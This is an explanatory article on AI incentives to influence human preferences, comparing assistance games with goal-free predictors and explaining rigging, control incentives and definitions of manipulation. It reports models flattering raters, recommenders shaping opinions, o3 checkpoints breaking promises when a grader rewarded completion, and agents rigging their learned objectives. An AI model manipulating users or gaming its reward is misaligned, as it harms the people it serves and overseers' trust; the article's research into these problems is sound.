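# Incentives to Influence Human Preferences: AI That Learns Our Objectives and AI That Only Predicts

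## Two designs: an assistant that learns what people want, and a predictor that wants nothing

An AI system has an incentive to influence human preferences when changing what people want, believe or do would raise the quantity the system optimises, or the quantity its developers use to choose between versions of it. This is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as the people they serve intend. It matters most for systems that learn about people from their behaviour, because such systems usually affect that behaviour too. A music service estimates a listener's taste from the songs she plays, but it also picks many of those songs, so a year of its playlists may change her taste.

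Two proposals for safe AI take opposite approaches to this problem. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants to build an objective-uncertain agent, a machine that serves people's objectives but starts out unsure what they are and learns about them from what people do. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, wants to build a goal-free predictor, a system that gives probabilities for statements and has no preference among outcomes in the world.

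### Some terms from machine learning

A household robot that makes coffee can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to what happens. It might add points for a hot cup on the table and subtract a few for a spill. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing its next action based on what it has observed, such as "start the machine when the bedroom light goes on". *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error that adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

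A *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before new evidence arrives, and a *posterior* is its probability afterwards. A robot new to a household might start out treating it as equally likely that its owner drinks coffee or that she drinks tea. After she comes home with three bags of coffee beans, the posterior for coffee is much higher. Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

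*Training loss* measures how badly a model's outputs fit the examples it learns from. For example, a weather model that gave a 90 per cent chance of rain on a day that stayed dry has a large loss for that day. *Training* is the period in which an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce this loss. *Deployment* is the period after training, when people use the model.

Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that a deployed system keeps behaving as if it were still receiving rewards, although developers used them only to adjust the network during training. He adds that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand for this mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness. The same is true of "want" below.

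### The assistance game

Russell's proposal starts from a criticism of what *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works for chess or Go, where the objective is easy to state. In the wider world, he argues, nobody can write down what people want completely and correctly, and a more capable machine pursues the faulty version more effectively.

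The problem is older than computers, and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, borrows an example from the management literature in which universities reward good grades in the hope of producing knowledge and some students respond with organised cheating. His modern example is a recommender system that maximises engagement and ends up promoting polarising or addictive material. The system has optimised the objective its designers gave it, without any malfunction.

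In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell states his alternative as three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is at first uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the mathematical version, which researchers now usually call the assistance game. Its two players, a human and a robot, share one reward function, which depends on a parameter θ (theta) that encodes what the human wants. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a value of θ from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. In each round, both players observe the state of the world and act, and the world moves to a new state. Their reward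 for the round is R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ), where s is the state and a<sub>H</sub> and a<sub>R</sub> are the human's and robot's actions. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rounds counting for a little less.

A robot playing an assistance game helps the human get what they want, rather than adopting the human's desires as its own. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained the difference in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. Suppose a robot watches someone get up, wash and fetch a coffee. If it naively copied the person's objective, it would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it would have the person's coffee ready the next morning while they were still washing.

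The shared score also gives the human a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats all values as equally likely. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that assumes she chose this way would infer that θ is above 0.5, estimate it at 0.75, the average over that range, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot interprets this as a signal that she values the two almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 in the first round and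 gains 3.2 in the second.

In this example, the robot learns about θ only from her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, to act optimally, the robot needs to track only the current state of the world and its own posterior over θ. Its choices therefore depend on how it interprets her behaviour, and a misinterpretation can be hard to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analyse a small block-building task with two possible target shapes. If the robot treats the human's moves as plain demonstrations and initially assigns more than two-thirds probability to the wrong shape, it will complete that shape whatever the human does. To fix this, they propose a robot that expects the human to be teaching. They also note that exact solutions to assistance games generally require too much computation to find while a robot is running.

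For years this difficulty kept the games tiny. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used a larger one, a version of the block-building video game Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans, whereas earlier work had handled fewer than 20 goals. The assistant learned to predict both the plan and the person's next moves, and used those predictions to search ahead. People who built houses with it needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert.

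Laidlaw and colleagues claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive. They contrast these games with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, in which a model can score well by fooling the raters. In an assistance game the score depends on θ, so the assistant gains nothing by making a person wrongly believe that her house is finished.

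The claim is sound for the game as they define it, but it also relies on the researchers having chosen the simulation's house plan themselves and being able to compute the true score. With a real person, nobody can look up θ. The assistant has only its model of how her actions reflect θ, and whether the protection holds depends largely on that model. How the score is counted also matters. In one experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks rather than for the pair's. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may gain by keeping the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

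Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that building current systems as solutions to them would not by itself do much to reduce the largest risks. Human preferences can be changed, and Russell warns that a machine serving them might "gradually mold H's preferences in directions that make them easier to satisfy", where H is the human. He adds that culture and propaganda already mold people's preferences on behalf of those in power.

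### Scientist AI

Bengio instead responds to the trouble with objectives by trying to build a system without goals. Today's leading models first learn to imitate text, which people wrote in pursuit of their own goals, and then learn by trial and error to produce what raters approve of. Bengio traces flattery to the second stage, since raters often score pleasing text above true text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains the world from observations rather than acting in it to imitate or please anyone. Bengio and his colleagues expect it to help with scientific research and to check the actions that other, less trustworthy AI systems propose.

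The project is funded through LawZero, a research organisation that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a joint commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany.

The design centres on the Predictor, which takes in a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with 0.05 as the answer. An ordinary language model estimates the probability of the next word, and a false sentence can still be one that someone is very likely to write. LawZero therefore wants the data to present measurements as facts, and most other text as a record that a certain person made a certain claim. The Predictor then estimates how likely the claim is to be true.

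Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the current outline of the Predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They write its answer as Q(y | x), the probability of statement y in context x. The target for Q is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of y after a prior over how the world might be has been updated on a fixed dataset. Training compares Q only with that target, not with what happens after people receive its answers. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor "honest" when its answers depend only on the prior, the kind of model and the data, not on what those answers would cause. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it lacks data or computing power. They also call the Predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in which outcomes follow.

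The Predictor only outputs probabilities, so Scientist AI uses a scaffold to control what happens to them. The scaffold is ordinary program code that people can read and audit. It sends questions to the Predictor and either releases or withholds the answers. The part of the scaffold called the guardrail blocks answers likely to cause harm by querying the Predictor about the effects of the Predictor's own answers.

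LawZero illustrates the procedure with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. Before anyone sees that estimate, the scaffold requests two more: the probability of a harmful event if the user receives the answer, which is 30 per cent in the example, and the probability of the same event if the user receives nothing. If the gap between these two probabilities exceeds a threshold set by the designers, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead of the 55 per cent estimate.

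The argument that such a predictor is safe rests on its having no goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) break agency down into intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness, which is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it favours winning, whereas the laws of physics predict a great deal without favouring any outcome. They argue that a system with enormous intelligence and affordances but no goals has "no reason to use those affordances in any particular direction". Deception and manipulation are means to a goal, so a system without goals has no use for them, though it could still predict a liar's next move.

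This argument about motive is hard to fault, provided that training really does leave the Predictor without preferences. But it is narrower than it may sound, because Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and the safety of any agents that other people build on top of the Predictor. The Predictor's answers can also influence people without any motive behind them, just as a published election forecast can change how people vote.

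### Advice on A or B

A city employment office, for example, might run a service that advises people choosing between two retraining courses, A and B. Most applicants arrive with only a slight preference. Those the service steers towards A enrol, make friends, get used to the course, and later say they had wanted A all along. People steered towards B come to feel the same about B. But it is easier to please people with A, because it runs the same way for everybody, while B goes well only when the tutor and the work placement suit the student.

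Suppose first that the office uses an objective-uncertain agent. It talks to applicants, observes what they choose and how they fare, infers what each of them wants, and tries to bring that about. But it can also succeed by changing what they want. A few well-placed remarks can turn an applicant who might have flourished in B into a contented student of A, whose wants are easy to satisfy.

Now suppose the office uses a goal-free predictor. A clerk enters the statement "In a year this applicant will be glad to have chosen A", and both the clerk and the applicant see the probability on the screen. It is high, which encourages her, and she enrols. She comes to like the course, and the office records her satisfaction. Those records may later be included in the data for the next predictor.

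Both systems influence her, in that their output changes what she prefers, believes or does. That alone does not show that either has an incentive to do so. A storm forecast empties the beach, although nobody trained the forecaster to empty beaches. A system's effect on people is separate from whether training or later selection favours the system because of that effect, and from whether the system could produce it on purpose if asked. The remaining questions are whether the assistant gains by changing the person whose objective it is supposed to learn, and whether the predictor, which has no stake in whether she picks A or B, has the same incentive.

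## What it means for a system to have an incentive to influence people

Whether the assistant or the predictor has an incentive to influence applicants depends on what counts as an incentive. In everyday use, a salesperson has an incentive to push a product if she knows she will earn a commission on it. Machine-learning researchers use the word even when no one knows about the benefit. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* to the extent that a behaviour would improve a learner's performance, meaning its reward, accuracy or whatever else the training measures. An incentive can therefore be present even if the learner never discovers it.

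### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues therefore add more terms. An incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the incentivised behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it actually performs the behaviour.

One example is a recommender whose score depends on how accurately it predicts clicks. Some readers are easier to predict than others, so the score would rise if the unpredictable ones stopped visiting. That incentive exists whatever algorithm the developers choose. It stays hidden from an algorithm that learns from one click at a time, because such an algorithm gets no information about who comes back later. Adding an outer layer of optimisation that compares several recommenders over a longer period and copies the best can reveal the incentive, as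 happened in simulations by Krueger and colleagues. Even then, the recommender may not act on it, because working out which articles drive people away may be too hard, or changing the interests of the readers who stay may raise the score more.

"Hidden" here means hidden from the learner. Developers hide an incentive on purpose when they use a test set, the examples they hold back to check a finished model. The model would score better if it had memorised the test answers, but it never sees them during training. A hidden incentive can look the same as an absent one. A team that sees no sign of its recommender driving readers away might change the training procedure for an unrelated reason and reveal to the recommender an incentive that was already there.

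Removing an incentive to change people's preferences also differs from adding an incentive to preserve them. Krueger and colleagues often prefer removing the incentive, because people change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence, and a system should not prevent that. If the employment office penalised its adviser every time an applicant's preference shifted, the adviser would score better by not mentioning that course B had just lost its tutor. An adviser with no incentive either way could pass on the news.

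Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) base a training method on this distinction in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method trains a system so that it gains nothing by changing the delicate part, but does not require the system to keep that part unchanged.

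A system with no incentive to influence a delicate variable may still change it by accident, so the method is safe only if accidental pressure is unlikely to do damage. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut even when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to accidental pressure, but say that nobody yet knows how to prove this for any system. They also cite Armstrong and Gorman's warning that if a delicate variable is statistically related to the score, a system might influence it systematically even with no incentive to do so.

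### Following the arrows

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a test for incentives that uses a causal influence diagram. Each node in the diagram is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. One node is the system's decision and another is its score. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable when controlling that variable is a means of changing the score. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the score.

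A recommender scored on clicks decides which posts to show a reader. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what they are shown. Another runs from the posts to the reader's later opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks. The path posts → opinions → clicks is complete, so the recommender can have an incentive to change the reader's opinions. For instance, posts that stir up strong emotions might make her clicks easier to predict, and so raise the click rate. Her original opinions also affect her clicks, and the recommender would do better if it could choose them. But it has no control incentive on them, because they existed before the first post and so no arrow leads to them from the decision.

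A weather forecaster chooses what probability of rain to publish. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the forecast and the actual weather to the forecaster's accuracy score. Another arrow runs from the forecast to the number of people on the beach. That path stops there because the crowd affects neither the weather nor the score, so the forecast empties the beach only as a side effect. If the forecaster had to predict the size of the crowd instead, the crowd would help determine the score, completing the path forecast → crowd → score.

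The definition behind the drawing compares two expected scores. U is the score under an optimal policy, and U(X<sub>d</sub>) is the score if everything went on as before except that variable X took the value it would have had under some decision d. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if the expected values of U and U(X<sub>d</sub>) differ for every optimal policy.

Suppose the best policy shows a reader a political post that makes her angrier, and she clicks with probability 0.6. Suppose the probability would be only 0.4 if she saw the same post but held the opinions she would have had after an apolitical one. The difference of 0.2 is the part of the score that comes from changing her opinions. Replacing one beach crowd with another, by contrast, would not change the rain forecaster's score.

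If the diagram is correct, the absence of a path rules out a control incentive, but a path shows only that one is possible, because the effect along it may be zero. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of incentives and that it requires knowing the causal structure first. That structure is difficult to specify for people, because it is often unclear where a belief ends and a preference begins, and therefore which nodes to draw.

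The drawing also helps with redesigning the recommender. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring it on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the reader's preferences. The recommender still gains by choosing posts she would like, but no longer by changing her opinions. This works only if the model predicts what she would click on with her original opinions. If the model has learned from readers whom earlier posts had already changed, the path through opinions returns, and the recommender can again gain by changing them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the reader saw that post on its own.

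### Side effects and intentions

An incentive is a feature of a system's situation, whereas an intention explains why the system acted as it did. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for intention that does not require examining an agent's internal workings. Under this test, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

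In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He knew what would happen to the car, but Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if it gives the agent a reason to act.

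The same test separates the forecaster from a bad adviser. The forecaster would still have forecast rain if a forecast of sunshine had been certain to empty the beach too, so it did not forecast rain in order to empty the beach. Suppose the adviser makes a few remarks that turn an applicant towards A. If silence had been certain to turn her towards A too, and the adviser would then have done equally well by saying nothing, it made the remarks in order to change what she wanted. Ward and colleagues prove that their graphical conditions for intention are the same as those for an instrumental control incentive. So wherever the diagram rules out a control incentive on people's preferences, it also rules out an intention, in this sense, to change them.

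### When influence becomes manipulation

Plenty of intentional influence is welcome, as when a teacher changes what a pupil believes about fractions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing accounts of manipulation by four possible conditions: the system has an *incentive* to change the person, it acts with *intent*, its influence is *covert*, and the influence does *harm*. A system acts with intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, which implies nothing about its inner life. Its influence is covert if the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. The paper does not settle on a definition, because every condition has problems.

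Suppose an applicant is set on A but changes her mind when the adviser shows her, truthfully, that people who finish B earn far more. The adviser may well have had an incentive to change her mind, and may have intended to. On Carroll and colleagues' view, this is persuasion because she knows what the adviser is doing and agrees to it. If she knew but did not agree, it would be coercion.

Some researchers would classify all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a program that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn faster would then count as manipulative, even though it is meant to change what pupils believe. People can also manipulate others with true statements, as when someone keeps a friend from flying by talking about real recent crashes.

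Covertness is the condition they are most inclined to require, though it is hard to define. People may not know that a system is operating, or they may know that but not how it was trained, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance matters. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

A nudge can also occur without anyone designing it. The office's form might list A first because the list is alphabetical, and hurried applicants might tick the first box. The influence is covert and may harm someone who belonged in B, but there is no incentive or intent behind it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) would not count this as manipulation, because its definition requires influence that *deliberately* bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety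 Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes manipulation as influence exerted to achieve a goal. A definition based only on effects on people would include the form.

Designed nudges show that people disagree about what counts as harm. Changing the default on organ-donor forms can greatly increase registrations, because people tend to leave the default alone. Some would call that beneficial manipulation, and others would say that bypassing people's deliberation harms them even when the result is good. How far a person has changed is a poor measure of harm, because people change anyway, often for the better. Comparing a person with who they would have become without the system requires deciding what "without the system" means. For a news feed, it could mean posts in random order, a competitor's feed or no feed at all.

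Flattery that emerges from training is the hardest to classify. Nobody designed it, but training on raters' approval strengthens it, so the model has an incentive to flatter and acts on it. The influence is covert if a user takes the praise at face value, and it harms her if she then submits weak work.

The dispute is over intent. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that a person can manipulate others without being aware of intending to, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasises covert optimisation for an objective the user has not agreed to, and does not require every feature on its list to be present. Flattery by a model could fit either account. The model may also have learned to flatter by imitating flatterers in novels and on the internet, in which case examining its reward function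 would not reveal the cause.

A reasonable working definition of manipulation is influence that a system is disposed to exert for its own ends and that bypasses the person's informed judgment. This excludes the alphabetical form and the good argument. It does not settle whether flattery is manipulation, because it is unclear whether the trained model has any ends or whether only the training process favoured the result.

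### The model or the process that shaped it

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to attribute the incentive to the training process. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent by itself. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. The paper applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process would find a new policy in a changed environment, but a finished policy with its settings frozen generally would not adapt.

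A related objection is that reward shapes a model without becoming its goal. Each reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot that earns points for binning rubbish may learn to grab any rubbish it sees, without representing the points. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. On this view, we can't infer that approval is a model's goal just because training rewarded it.

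*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* accepts that reward alone does not determine a model's motives. Its central claim is that a pattern inside a model gains influence when it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and different patterns can pass the same selection. A chatbot might flatter raters by reflex, because it has worked out what they like, or because it has some long-term aim and flattery will lead its developers to deploy it unchanged. If all of these earn the same ratings, training does not favour any one of them, although they could lead to very different behaviour once the raters are gone. What the model learned before reinforcement learning also affects which one emerges.

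Recent evidence shows that some models learn to track what earns reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

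A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The documents described what the grader liked but did not reward the models for acting on it, so the models connected the belief to the behaviour themselves.

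This counts against a strong version of the objection, which says that reinforcement learning does not produce models that act on what they think will be rewarded. It does not refute the weaker version, since the earlier model responded much less and the definition of reward does not guarantee the later result. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to protect some other goal. The experiment also offered no opportunity to change what the grader likes, which is different from doing what the grader already likes.

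So we have to ask the question separately for the model and for the process. An objective-uncertain agent chooses its actions by their expected score, so if changing a person raises that score, the agent itself has an incentive to do it. A goal-free predictor has no such score, but the people who run it might still create outside pressure towards influencing people. Suppose the employment office tries two versions of its predictor for a year and keeps the one whose applicants report more satisfaction. One version happens to overstate how much people will enjoy A, so more of them enrol, settle in and give high marks. The office keeps that version because of its effect on applicants, although neither version had a preference between A and B. This is *outer selection*, in which someone chooses among models, settings or saved versions by looking at results after deployment. Carroll and colleagues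 warn that repeated retraining and tuning could create a similar pressure towards whatever most increases a company's profits, even when each model optimises only a short-term measure.

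## When a learner can steer which objective it learns

An objective-uncertain agent acts while it is still learning what a person wants. If its actions can change which objective it ends up with, it may gain by steering towards one that is easy to satisfy. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out when such steering is possible. "Online" here means the agent learns its reward function while acting on it.

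*Learning and manipulating learning*, a less technical companion piece, shows how easily steering can be mistaken for learning. Someone flips a coin and leaves it on a rock, and the side showing will decide an AI's objective. The AI initially gives each side a 50% chance, then visits the rock an hour later and updates on what it finds. This is ordinary learning from evidence. But the AI can also turn the coin over, and its update rule will treat the new side exactly as it would have treated the old one.

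### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues call the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations its *history*, h. A *reward-learning process* is any rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability once the history is complete:

P(R | h)

This definition is broad enough to cover both an agent that asks its programmer a question and one that writes down its own answer and then reads it.

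To separate the good cases from the bad ones, let μ (mu) stand for a possible environment, meaning a full account of how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. The agent has a prior over environments and updates it on the history. A process is *uninfluenceable* if there is a fixed rule P(R | μ), linking environments to reward functions, such that for every history

P(R | h) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

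In words, the right objective depends only on which world the agent is in, and the agent's experience matters only as evidence about which world that is. Its actions can reveal the right objective but can't change it.

A weaker property concerns averages. An agent that is still unsure after a history can weight each candidate by its probability, which gives an average reward function E(h) = Σ<sub>R</sub> P(R | h) × R. If two candidates are equally likely, for instance, it scores each outcome by the mean of the two. A process is *unriggable* if

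Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | π) × E(h)

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the episode onwards. In other words, no plan changes the objective that the agent should expect to end up with. Ordinary evidence behaves the same way. A geologist who gives a site a 30 per cent chance of holding oil cannot pick a survey that she expects, on average, to raise that figure.

If the sum does depend on the policy, the process is *riggable*. The coin on the rock is riggable because the AI can set it to heads every time.

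### Asking a parent

The main example in *Pitfalls* is a child choosing between two careers, banker and doctor. The child asks one parent, treats the answer as final and adopts the matching reward function. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. Whether asking a parent counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

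Suppose first that the parents always agree and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". The child then learns the same fact about the world from either parent, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. The expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 whichever parent the child asks.

Now suppose that each parent's answer is an independent coin toss. Whichever parent the child asks, the expected reward is still 5.5 and the average objective is still half banker and half doctor, so the process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable, because no fixed rule can assign a correct career to the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of banker, so banker would have to be correct in every world that fits the mother's answer, including this one. By the same reasoning, doctor would also have to be correct in this world,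 because a child who asks the father becomes certain of doctor.

Finally, suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10, compared with 1 for asking the father. The process is riggable because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

Cases in between work the same way. If the mother says "banker" with probability p, asking her is worth 10p + (1 − p), or 1 + 9p, and the same formula holds for the father with his own probability. The process is unriggable only if the two probabilities are equal. If they are 0.7 and 0.4, asking the mother is worth 7.3 and asking the father 4.6. The child then has a reason to ask the mother that is unrelated to the quality of her advice.

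The same problem can arise at the employment office. If its adviser takes whatever an applicant says at the end of the interview as her objective, and its remarks during the interview can sway what she says, the learning process is riggable in favour of the easier course.

A small design change can cause the problem. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for letting in users who know the password. The bot works as intended when all it can do is ask users for passwords and check them. Once it can send users other messages, it can earn more reward by telling them the password and then asking for it.

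### Reversing the objective without changing the average

An agent with an unriggable learning process may still be able to steer which objective it learns in individual cases, as long as the average stays the same. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. If it gets white, its reward function gives 1 when white wins, and if it gets black, 1 when white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides.

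The agent has a 50 per cent chance of ending up with the reward for a white win whether or not it makes the swap. The average objective stays the same, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, an agent playing white is rewarded when white fails to win. Losing on purpose is far easier than winning, so the best policy is to make the swap and lose deliberately.

Ryan Carey, in a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggests a parallel with medical treatment. Uninfluenceability is like requiring that a treatment have no effect on any individual, while unriggability is like requiring that it have no effect on average. A drug that adds a year to half its patients' lives and takes a year from the other half has no effect on average, but it affects every patient. The chess agent's swap likewise changes the objective in every game.

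Even so, Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two properties are nearly equivalent. For any unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable one, usually over a larger set of possible environments. The new process gives each observation the same probability as the original did and yields the same average reward function after every history. The agent's expected score depends only on these probabilities and averages, so its best behaviour is the same under both processes.

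This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the new process can use objectives that nobody proposed. In the example where the parents answer independently, it has to assign an objective to each of the four possible worlds. If both parents say "banker", the objective is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward, which penalizes success as a doctor even though neither parent suggested that. If both say "doctor", the weights are reversed, and if they disagree, the objective is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward. A child who hears "banker" from the mother does not know whether the father agrees, and the average of the objectives in those two worlds is exactly the banker reward.

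The theorem preserves the best behaviour, so the chess agent would still throw the game under the equivalent uninfluenceable process. The larger set of environments that makes this equivalence possible includes strange ones, in which how the coin lands depends on whether the agent makes the swap. Uninfluenceability therefore protects a person only if the rule linking worlds to objectives correctly identifies what she wants.

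*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out a practical difference too. The equivalent uninfluenceable process stays stable when the agent gets extra information. Suppose the child overhears that the mother is going to say "banker". If the parents decide independently, the father's answer is still a coin toss, so asking the mother is now worth 10 and asking the father 5.5. The process looked unriggable, but the extra information has made it riggable. If a single hidden fact determines both answers, what the child overheard applies equally to the father, and the child gains nothing by choosing between them.

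### A certain loss under every objective

A riggable learner may accept a result that is worse by every standard it could end up with. Take the parents who are known to disagree, and charge the child 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career follows. The scores are then:

| Reward function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point more than asking the mother in both rows. But the choice of parent also determines the row. A child who asks the mother becomes a banker and scores 9, while a child who asks the father becomes a doctor and scores 1, so the child asks the mother.

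Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never takes a guaranteed loss of this kind if it acts optimally. They also prove a partial converse, that for every riggable process, the candidate reward functions can be replaced, without changing the structure of the learning, so that taking a guaranteed loss is the best policy. A particular riggable agent may never behave this badly with the objectives its designers gave it, but its learning process does nothing to prevent it.

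### Learning what the person would have said

An AI can still steer what it learns when it questions people more carefully. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that must find out whether people prefer cake or death by asking one of two guards, one honest and the other a liar. Working out which guard is honest before asking him is a riggable process. If death is easier to provide, the AI can stop just short of certainty about who is honest and never ask, or it can force the honest guard to say "death". Picking a guard at random and believing him is a proper learning process because the answer depends on a fact about the world, although the AI may pick the liar and get the wrong answer.

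The repair that Armstrong and colleagues propose is to base the objective on a counterfactual, meaning something that would have happened under other circumstances. The designers choose a default policy in advance, such as walking straight to the mother. The right objective is then whatever the original learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that default:

P(R | μ) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | default, μ) × P(R | h)

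The default is fixed, so the result depends only on the environment, and the new process is uninfluenceable. This works for any learning process, including a riggable one.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent is told to pursue the objective that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot change that objective. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. If it refers to what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing about its objective by doing so.

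They tested the repair in a small simulated grid. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Collecting the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, collecting the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor reward function, and every move subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits, and stays at 50-50 between the two reward functions if it visits neither. The counterfactual agent's default is to go to the mother, so her answer is correct by definition. Both agents learned by trial and error, over 1,000 runs for each set-up.

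| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents always agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. The standard agent goes there too, but first walks to the mother and back to get an answer it could already predict. This detour is a certain loss, because going directly north would have been better under both reward functions.

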